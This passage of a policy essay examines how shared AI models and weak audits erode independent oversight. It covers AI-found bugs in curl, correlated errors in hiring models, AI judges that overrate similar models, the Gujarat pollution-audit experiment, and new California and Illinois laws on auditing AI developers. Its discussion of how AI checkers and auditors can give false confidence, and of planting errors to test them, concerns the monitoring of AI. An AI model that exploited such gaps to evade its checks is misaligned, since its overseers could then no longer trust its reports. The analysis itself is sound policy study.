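This is hard to reconcile with curl's experience of accurate reports. Stenberg credits better AI tools for the improvement and says many other projects have noticed it too. But curl had also stopped paying for reports, while Google was still offering rewards. Those rewards may have kept attracting people who send whatever a model produces, though these figures can't separate the two explanations.

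The Internet Bug Bounty, a programme funded by software companies, has paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012. It paused new submissions because AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws and projects had limited capacity to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that this decision forced Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript, to pause its own rewards, because it had relied on the programme's money since 2016.

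In March, a group of companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $12.5 million for open-source security, ITPro reports. At Contrast Security's rate, that would pay people to review about a hundred scans of large applications.

### How many of the findings are real

The curl project has published unusually clear results from two scans with Anthropic's AI. The table also shows the project's figures for outside reports in spring 2026, nearly all of which people wrote with AI's help.

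| Source | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan with the Mythos model, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner service, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |
| Outside reports, spring 2026, per 100 | 100 | 15–16 | about 30 | about 55 |

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that 41 of the November scan's 45 findings identified a real problem, a false alarm rate of 9%. But Anthropic's service had labeled all 45 as vulnerabilities, and 89% of those labels were wrong. The label matters because a claimed vulnerability takes priority over other work, and once the project publishes one, packagers and users everywhere have to respond. The project might have confirmed a few more earlier in the year, before it raised its threshold for the mildest category.

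Many of the problems were also theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them. The change recommended in one finding would have created the flaw it was meant to fix, so someone on the team had to know the code well enough to reject it.

The curl code has been tested for decades, and the same tools would probably find more serious problems in a less carefully maintained project.

### AI review as an added check

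AI tools have nonetheless found many bugs that people missed. Stenberg estimates that they led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before May 2026, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. One release in 2026 fixed 18 vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*. The AI security company AISLE found the oldest, which dated from March 2001 and had been missed by every maintainer, packager and vendor who had handled the code since.

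In October the project fixed its first high-severity flaw in three years. AI presumably helped find that one too, since Stenberg (2026) wrote that month in *ignore the slop* that all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI to some extent.

The project also has AI tools comment on proposed changes before a maintainer accepts them. Stenberg thinks the accepted code would be worse without these comments, and stresses that they come on top of human review.

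The tools are less reliable at repairing flaws. In a test by researchers at the software company 1Password, 49.3% of AI-written patches left at least one route of attack open, according to TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026). The results improved when the researchers gave the AI more background information. In the November scan of curl, a few patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix.

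In the five-check example, adding an AI reviewer that also misses 20% of errors, independently of the others, would cut the number of errors reaching users from 3.2 to 0.64 per 10,000. If three of the five organizations then dropped their own checks because the AI seemed to make them unnecessary, 80 per 10,000 would reach users, 25 times as many as before the AI was added. To make up for those three checks, the AI would have to miss fewer than one error in 125.

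An AI reviewer might well be that good at finding some kinds of flaw, but somebody still has to decide what to do about each finding. Two weeks after the curl team received the November scan, eleven of the reported bugs were still unfixed.

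## Employers and lenders that rely on the same models

In the open-source example, five organizations checked the same code, and a flaw reached users only if all five missed it. Someone who applies to several employers has similar protection, because she stays out of work only if they all reject her. In both cases, the protection depends on the organizations or employers making different mistakes.

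### Ten employers

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all ten. If the employers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same screening model, they reject the same 100 people, who get no offers. Each employer's error rate is 10% either way, so none would notice the difference in its own records.

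Suppose one employer replaces the model with a human reviewer who wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, independently of the model. She accepts 80 of the 100 people the other nine employers reject, so only 20 people, or 2%, now get no offers. Her employer gains much less, because it pays her salary and turns away 200 qualified people instead of 100, though it can hire from the 80 without competition. If a second employer did the same, the number without offers would fall from 20 to 4, so its reviewer would help only 16 people, compared with 80 for the first. Each employer therefore has a reason to leave human review to another, as with other public goods.

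*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) mentions a real job applicant, Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one firm after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan nevertheless doubt that shared models shut more people out of work. The ten-employer example assumes that each employer makes an offer to everyone who passes its screen. But if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether or not the firms share a model, though sharing one changes who those ten are. With a shared model, the first firm's runner-up gets an offer from the next firm, whereas with different models even a candidate whom every model ranks second can miss out, because each firm may have a different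 first choice.

They also find no general reason to expect a shared model to exclude a particular ethnic group more often than separate models would, and point out that bias is easier to find in one model than in 90.

This reply works well for hiring but is weaker where the number of places can vary. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending, arguing that creditors have a roughly fixed sum to lend. But subprime lenders used fixed cutoffs, such as a credit score of 620, and could fund new loans by selling existing ones. There is also no quota when people check work for errors. If every engineering office uses the same flawed program, more bad designs get through, and no good design takes their place. The ten-employer example therefore fits the loss of oversight better than the job market.

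In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated hiring, using 20 language models to score 60 résumés for 30 jobs. In one simulation, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had each chosen a quarter at random instead, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% received none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have received no interview.

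In the second simulation, each firm hired one person. Applicants who found jobs were happiest with them when all the firms shared a model, because the top candidates had many offers to choose from. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chances when firms shared a model, but multiplied them by seven when firms chose at random. Among firms that used language models, hiring was worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model, and best when they used the latest model from each of several companies. The models date from 2024, and the researchers used their own ratings to decide who counted as a good candidate.

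### Why a hundred opinions may be worth fewer than two

Averaging several judgments usually gives a better one. Suppose n firms each estimate the risk of the same loan. Each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two firms have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as firms join, because their separate mistakes cancel out. The first doesn't depend on n, because averaging can't cancel a mistake that every firm makes. Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the number of independent opinions the group is equivalent to.

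| Correlation of errors | 2 firms | 10 firms | 100 firms | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When firms' errors have a correlation of 0.6, going from ten firms to a hundred reduces the variance of their average error only from 0.64σ² to 0.60σ². Adding one independent reviewer to the original ten firms reduces it to 0.48σ² if her opinion is weighted correctly, even if her errors have twice the variance of any firm's. Investors who relied on the rating models that failed together before 2008 had far fewer independent opinions than ratings.

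### A better ranking that leaves both firms worse off

A shared model can lower the quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than what it replaces and conditions are normal. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a more accurate ranking available to both.

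If both firms use the shared ranking, the one that hires second usually has to take the second name on the list. If it used its own evaluator, it would get the top name on a separate list, unless its rival had already hired that person. One of the theorem's two conditions is that when two equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the top name on either list is, on average, better than the second name on that list. The other is that the second firm does better when the first has used a less accurate ranking, because a better candidate may still be available.

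In one of their ranking models, the more pairs of candidates a list puts in the wrong order, the less likely that list is. Suppose three candidates are worth $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 to either firm. The firms' own evaluators rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives a firm's expected gain from its hire.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
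|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | $22,415 | $22,271 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $22,815 | $22,388 |

Each firm is better off using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up $27 worse off than if both had kept their evaluators. Together they miss the best candidate 12.4% of the time, up from 11.6%.

The loss from sharing the algorithm is tiny and occurs only within a narrow range of accuracy. If the algorithm put the best candidate first 61% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show small losses. In one, total quality falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's result drops from 0.552 to 0.551. In one standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market,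 concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan add that a firm can profit by looking for good candidates its rivals' shared model has missed.

In hiring, competition probably keeps the loss in average quality small. This is less reassuring about errors that harm outsiders, because the economic models behind that conclusion include only a hire's value to the firm. A company doesn't profit from catching such an error, for example by finding a defective beam that its rivals' software passed.

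### How often language models make the same mistake

Firms that buy models from different AI companies may still get models that make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs drawn from 71 models did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models that answered questions with more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

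Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, firms that upgrade to better models will make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. A 2025 study by Goel and colleagues, which Kim and colleagues summarize, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for accuracy and accounts for each model's confidence.

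Some of these shared mistakes may come from errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested got wrong, and on some of them every model chose the same answer. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong. A faulty key would make the best models' mistakes look most alike, since those models would most often choose the correct answer and be marked wrong. Multiple-choice questions are also a limited guide to how models err when they write a report or assess a borrower.

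The most recent measurement also comes from an exam-style test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A vote can't identify which one, but a person could by looking up the statute.

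### AI models that grade other models

Companies increasingly use one model to check another's work, because people are slow and expensive. Shared mistakes make the results look better than they are. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the model grading it gets 80 right, and both are wrong on 15. The grader marks an answer correct when it matches its own, so it accepts the 65 that both get right. If the two also give the same wrong answer on nine of the 15, the grader accepts those too, and the score is 74%. If they matched on only five of the 15, as expected by chance with three wrong options per question, the score would be the true 70%.

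Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake. Goel and colleagues likewise found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. This supports the warning from Catalini and colleagues that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, at least when the judge relies on its own answers. A judge that runs the code or checks a proof step by step can use other evidence.

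Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's bias towards each model against answers known to be correct. On difficult material, people usually have to supply those answers. A company that dismisses all its experts may therefore no longer be able to tell how far it can trust its AI checker.

### What a shared model stops people from learning

An employer finds out that a model underrated someone only by hiring her. If a shared model gives a good candidate a low score because of early bad luck, every employer may pass her over, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the score. Employers with separate records have more chances to discover the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to shared models. In their simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information chose better people than firms that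 shared a single model of similar quality.

But one model that pooled all the firms' separate information did even better. Shared software therefore avoids this harm if it combines enough independent judgments, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt that collecting them would be practical. A firm that expects to use the pooled model also has little reason to pay for a separate judgment to contribute.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when people and a shared AI model learn from each other. Two of its four authors, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, also helped write the model of knowledge collapse. In this paper's model, each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages her beliefs with those of people she knows. An AI system trains on a weighted average of everybody's beliefs, and people give some weight to its output.

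There are two groups, and people listen mostly to their own. Even without AI, the larger group has too much influence. If it is twice the size of the other, its fair share of the training data is two-thirds. If the two groups rely on the AI equally, giving the larger group more than 80% of the weight leaves society's final belief further from the truth than having no AI. Giving the smaller group extra weight helps only when the groups are moderately separate. A model that updates very quickly trains largely on beliefs it has already shaped, and beyond a certain speed no range of training weights reliably improves learning across different societies.

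The paper then compares one global system with several local ones. Suppose one region depends on farming and another on mining, and each has a local lender that learns from people who know its industry. In the paper's model, such local systems improve learning on every topic compared with having none. Replacing them with a single system worsens learning on at least one topic. A national credit model that drew 70% of its evidence from the farming region on every question would learn too little about mines from miners.

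Much of this result follows from the assumptions. Each local system trains only on the group with first-hand knowledge, while the global system must use the same weights for every topic. A real language model can give more weight to miners on mining and to farmers on farming, if its training data include both. The theorem is a good argument against uniform weighting, but it doesn't show that a large model must be worse than several small ones.

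### How independent human reviewers are

People share biases too. Hedden and Raghavan cite studies in which hiring managers overrated attractive candidates and underrated people with foreign accents. Ten human recruiters might all reject someone because of her accent, so the figure of one in ten billion was never realistic.

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first is even less independent because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. Suppose the reviewer in the ten-employer example follows the model on 75% of applications and judges the rest herself. Of the 100 qualified people whom the model rejects, she now also rejects 80 instead of 20, so 8% of qualified applicants get no offers from anyone. Applicants lose most of the benefit of her work, even though her employer pays her the same salary.

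People also make the opposite mistake of relying on AI too little. In a review, Singh and colleagues describe a study of radiologists who, on average, did no better with an AI's predictions because they gave the predictions too little weight. They also describe a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself.

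These results fit a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues also summarize. It found that people working with AI often did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, especially when that was the AI. Later theoretical work suggests reasons and remedies. De Véricourt and Gürkan (2026) argue that people who supervise an AI may never learn whether it is better than they are, because of how they verify its output. Dai and Singh (2025) conclude that if doctors rely too heavily on a first opinion, AI should act as a gatekeeper for low-risk patients and as a second opinion for high-risk ones.

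Vaccaro and colleagues' finding is a strong objection to the claim that adding a person improves an organization's own decisions, but a weaker one to the claim that human judgment benefits others. The independent reviewer in the example makes twice as many mistakes as the model, yet 80 people get an offer because of her. That benefit depends on her independence, which she is likely to lose if she sees the model's answer first.

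Some organizations already ask staff to commit to a judgment before consulting AI. An employer could also keep the model and have a reviewer read the applications it rejects, mixed with some it accepts so that she can't guess the model's decision. If she judges independently, the employer would wrongly reject only 2% of qualified applicants, so it would have its own reason to pay her. She would also let through some unqualified people, and reading every rejected application could take a lot of time.

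### A second person or a second model

An employer that wants a different assessment could instead buy another company's model, which costs far less than a reviewer. The table compares the options in the ten-employer example, with nine employers still using the shared model. The overlap figures are invented, except those that follow from the calculations above.

| What the tenth employer uses | Qualified people it wrongly rejects | Share of the shared model's wrongful rejections it repeats | Qualified people whom all ten reject |
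|---|---|---|---|
| The shared model | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| A person who usually follows the model | 12.5% | 80% | 8% |
| Another company's model | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| A person with some of the same biases | 20% | 40% | 4% |
| An independent person | 20% | 20% | 2% |

For applicants, how many mistakes employers' screening decisions share matters more than how accurate each decision is. Using a different model is better for applicants than adding a human reviewer who follows the shared model, and the different model is no less accurate for the employer than the shared one. A reviewer is better than a different model only if she repeats fewer of the shared model's mistakes, which is most likely when she has information that neither model has, such as from a call to a former employer.

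The first simulation by Kim and colleagues suggests that variety among models can help many more applicants get an interview. With 20 firms, it cut the share of applicants without one from 75% to about 20%. But some of that variety may be noise. Choosing at random would leave almost nobody without an interview, yet it would be a very poor way to hire, so a second model is useful only if it is sometimes right when it disagrees with the first.

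No employer can measure the overlap in rejections from its own records, because it would need to know whom the others rejected. New York City's Local Law 144 requires companies to audit their hiring algorithms, but according to Kim and colleagues, hardly anyone has studied what happens when several firms use the same one. An audit of a single employer in the example would show that it wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, but not whether those people found work elsewhere.

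## Outside auditors of factories and AI developers

New York's hiring law relies on outside auditors. If such auditors do the job well, a firm that has dismissed its own reviewers can buy review from specialists, and the dismissals do little harm to other people. But the firm usually chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008.

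### Made-up pollution readings

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires an audit firm, which visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. On paper, an auditor that files a false report can lose its certificate, and a factory that files no report can lose its water and electricity.

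Hardly anybody trusted the audit reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably making up at least some of their readings.

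The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories, half of which came under new rules. The researchers assigned each factory in that half an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges, which never audited such factories themselves, made surprise visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500.

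Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. In the table, "just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings of airborne particles that were just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
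| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings exceeded it. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit where the new rules applied, so the new rules didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

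About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. The drop was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group affect the 0.21 estimate, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped.

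How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains why only the worst polluters cleaned up. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities over 70% of the time. It did so in under 10% of cases when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit.

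### Why the auditors became more honest

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. By their estimate, taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than making them up, while the new rules raised pay by only 21,000. An auditor who expected nobody to repeat the readings could have kept the extra money and continued to make them up.

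Repeating the readings would probably not have been enough either, because if factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have won auditors business. Random assignment removed that reward, but the old price wouldn't have covered the work. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped too, because the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped when the bonus began and didn't jump elsewhere. That evidence is weaker than the rest of the experiment's because the researchers introduced the bonus at every factory under the new rules at once, so anything else that changed at those factories that year could also explain the jump.

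The repeated readings were also effective because violations were common. In the comparison group, the colleges found that about 44% of readings exceeded the limit. Suppose an auditor invents 50 readings, all within the limit, and a college repeats ten of them. If the readings are unrelated, the chance that at least one of the ten exceeds the limit is 99.7%. If only 1% of true readings were over the limit, the chance would be less than 10%.

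AI auditors will often be in the second position, because the most serious failures are rare. A regulator that repeated a fifth of their tests might learn very little about whether they had tested properly. Planted errors, which Yin and colleagues recommend for a firm's own checkers, would help here too. The regulator could give an auditor a model with a hidden flaw and see whether the auditor reported it.

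The Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put its benefits at $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the scheme lasted longer. In a typical year, about 30% of factories filed no report despite the threatened penalties, and these probably included some of the dirtiest.

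### California's two laws

In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI audits. Neither adopts the central features of the Gujarat experiment.

SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations," which assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, describes the framework as voluntary. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for approving these organizations. They must be free of the developer's control, but the developer may pay them at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each must report its methods to the agency and the legislature every year.

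AB 1405 is narrower, regulating audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. From January 2029, only auditors on a state register may sell these audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from assessing systems they helped build and requires them to keep their evidence for ten years. They must also list anything they were supposed to assess but didn't, and any important gaps in their access. The report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

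| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat experiment | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random | The developer, if it wants an audit | Normally the company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central fund | The developer may pay | Normally the company |
| What the auditor can see | The factory, three times a year | The same | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the company agrees to, with gaps stated |
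| Who checks the auditor | The regulator, rarely | Colleges repeat 20% of readings | The agency can withdraw its approval | The agency can investigate complaints |

Despite the ban on payment by result in SB 813, a developer can still reward a favourable report by paying every auditor the same flat fee and giving next year's contract to the one who found the least. The complaints procedure in AB 1405 is also limited, because outsiders who never see a report can hardly notice that it is wrong. The auditor's own employees can notice, and the law protects them if they report misconduct.

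### Compulsory audits and voluntary pledges

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which MLex (2026) describes as the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. From 2028, these developers must be audited every year, even if they expect an unfavourable result. Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, but under the old rules the requirement mainly guaranteed business for auditors who made up their numbers. Whether the Illinois audits are better will depend a great deal on who picks the auditors and whether anyone repeats their work.

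OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law and both California laws, but they would prefer a national standard. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside audits and override state laws that impose new duties of this kind, but it had made no progress by September. BSA, a trade group for software companies, objects that California is building its own system while national and international standards are still developing. The objection is fair on cost, since a developer could end up paying for several overlapping audits, though SB 813 requires the agency to accept equivalent reports where it can.

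Companies have also made voluntary promises. Six technology companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for outside auditors but isn't legally enforceable. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator could see a model during development and read records that an auditor who visits once a year wouldn't know to ask for. But the company could end the arrangement, and an evaluator who had spent a year among its staff might find it awkward to criticize them or might want a job there.

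### Checking whether the human checkers work

Even an honest auditor needs something to measure, and human oversight is harder to measure than sulphur dioxide. The EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much, and stop it when necessary. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of auditing such oversight.

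An auditor can assess human oversight with a checklist, confirming that the overseers have been trained and warned about trusting the system too much, and that there is a stop button. This is cheap, but a firm whose reviewer approves everything could still pass. The auditor could instead watch overseers at work and count how many errors they catch.

Such a test can take a long time. To tell a reviewer who catches 90% of errors from one who catches 70%, an auditor would want to see how each handles about 50 errors. If the AI errs on one item in a hundred and each item takes a minute, each reviewer would have to check 5,000 items, which would take about 83 hours. Planting errors in one item in ten would cut the time to about eight hours.

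Langer and colleagues add that the testers need training in psychology or a related field, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another. They suggest starting with a checklist and running tests where its results are unclear. This would save money, but it would miss a firm whose paperwork is in order but whose reviewers have stopped paying attention. They also warn that, until there are concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

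### What specialists can supply

An audit firm can use scarce experts more efficiently than its clients. Suppose each developer needs a specialist in biological weapons for ten weeks a year. If five developers each employed their own, all five specialists would have little to do for most of the year, whereas an audit firm could serve all five developers with one specialist. That specialist would also see the mistakes of five companies instead of one, and would probably become better at finding them.

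An auditor's clients have little reason to pay for work that mainly helps other people. In Gujarat, much of the benefit went to people who lived near the factories or downstream and had not hired an auditor. A developer might pay an auditor to find a flaw in its own model, but not to warn rivals whose models have the same flaw. If the report stays private, as AB 1405 permits, each rival may have to pay to find the flaw again.

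Concentrating audits in a few firms has the same drawback as sharing a hiring model. If one firm audits twenty developers with the same AI tool, any kind of flaw it misses will go undetected at all twenty, whereas at least one of twenty separate review teams would probably have caught it. The average developer may still be no worse off, and may even gain if the auditor applies lessons from one client to the next. SB 813 gives California some chance of noticing when many audits depend on the same tool, because auditors who apply for approval must say which technologies and methods they propose to use.

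### Where the auditors come from

Gujarat had plenty of auditors. Each team needed people with degrees in chemistry, biology and two kinds of engineering, but universities produce many such graduates, and more auditors wanted to join the experiment than it could use. People who can test an advanced AI model are much scarcer, and many of them presumably work for the developers.

Suppose ten developers dismiss five testers each, and an audit firm hires 30 of the 50. If the testers had often been idle, the 30 may do as much checking as the 50 did, and the other 20 can do something more useful. If the audit firm also trains ten beginners a year, the stock of shared expertise grows. But if it hires only people the developers trained, and the developers no longer train anyone, the experts have just changed employers, and their number will fall as they retire.

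An audit firm has the usual reason to neglect training, which is that developers can hire away the people it trains. AB 1405 does little to prevent this. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only forbids them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. The earlier rule would have given auditors less reason to please a future employer, but it might also have discouraged people from entering the profession, since developers can probably pay them more. If former auditors join developers, the audit firm loses their skill at finding errors, but the public doesn't, because they can still use it at the developer.

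AB 1405 may also draw accountants into AI auditing, because it treats licensed accountants who follow their professional standards as meeting its rules on independence. Accountants know how to test whether a company follows its procedures, but that doesn't qualify them to judge whether a model will deceive its users. Their professional code does, however, require them to be competent for the work they accept.

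### Liability, insurance and limited assets

A firm that has to pay for the harm it causes has its own reason to buy outside review. Suppose an AI developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a review that costs $4 million a year would halve that chance. The review would prevent an average of $5 million of damage a year, so a developer that would have to pay for all the damage should buy it.

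A developer with $2 billion can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders. The review saves this developer $1 million a year on average, so it isn't worth $4 million. The developer would need assets of at least $8 billion before the review paid for itself. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this limit in 1986 as the "judgment proof" problem. People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it or insure against it. Full insurance would cost the developer at least $10 million a year, while its own expected loss is only $2 million.

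If the law made the developer insure against the whole $10 billion, the insurer could offer to cut the premium from $10 million to $5 million in return for a review. The developer would then spend $4 million on the review to save $5 million on the premium. The insurer would also want to choose the auditor, or at least check its work, because a lenient report could cost the insurer a lot of money. This would remove much of the conflict of interest that corrupted the audits in Gujarat.

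Insurance works only if the insurer can tell a good review from a bad one. Otherwise the insurer has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured developer has little financial reason to be careful. Insurers also have few past AI disasters from which to calculate a premium, and their assets are limited. If many of their customers rely on the same model, one flaw could lead them all to file claims at once.

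Catalini and colleagues are more optimistic about this market. They expect companies to sell AI's work with a guarantee against its errors, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". They also expect much of the profit in an automated economy to go to whoever can bear and price such risks. But they want governments to treat the means of verification as public goods, so they don't expect the market to supply everything.

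California's SB 813 gives developers a modest legal reason to buy an audit. In a lawsuit over harm, having had an audit is relevant but doesn't settle the case, and the court can ask how good the audit was. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an earlier draft would in some cases have given certified developers an affirmative defense, a legal argument that can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's account is true. That would have created much more demand for audits, but some of it would have come from developers who wanted the certificate without the scrutiny.

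### When an audit can replace a firm's own reviewers

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between correcting individual outputs before they do harm, watching many outputs over time to redesign a system, and enforcing laws and contracts. An auditor who visits once a year can help enforce the rules and may notice that a system has become less accurate, but she can't stop a wrong diagnosis from reaching a patient. A hospital that replaced its senior radiologist with an annual audit would therefore lose protection against such errors, even if the audit were excellent. It would also need someone who understood the auditor's report well enough to act on it.

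Outside auditors can replace a firm's own checks on work that can wait for a periodic review, and they can improve on those checks where the firm had no reason to check honestly. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this requires auditors who don't depend on the firm for their next contract, somebody who checks their findings, and a regulator that acts on them. For AI, it also requires new auditors, because otherwise the same few experts would be checking the same systems for a different employer.

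Once California has its register, the state could assign auditors from it to developers, pay them from a fee on the industry, and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn how a client works, as auditors of AI developers surely would. Developers would worry about showing their secrets to an auditor they hadn't chosen. For similar reasons, OpenAI's Chris Lehane, quoted by MLex, wants national standards for assessors' security and access.

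The small number of AI auditors may be a harder problem. Gujarat had more than 30 audit firms in each year of the experiment, so the regulator could have done without a dishonest one. If only four firms can test the most advanced models, a regulator that bars one loses a quarter of its auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that large auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to lose, but that this alone has not kept reporting reliable in the United States.

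## Nuclear operators and the rules for a shared resource

American nuclear plants recruit many of their outside inspectors from one another. In 1979 their owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects every plant and reports its findings to the plant's chief executive. Competing firms rarely pay to keep each other careful, so economists and political scientists have often asked how the nuclear industry got its members to do so.

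### Why an accident at one plant threatened the others

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier a valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back the cooling, but they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wanted to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

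Another bad accident could have turned Congress and the public against every reactor in the country, however well its owner ran it. According to INPO's own account in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), owners continue to support INPO because they recognize that any one company's actions affect all the others. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, adds that owners also had a financial reason, because the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, in effect made them each other's insurers.

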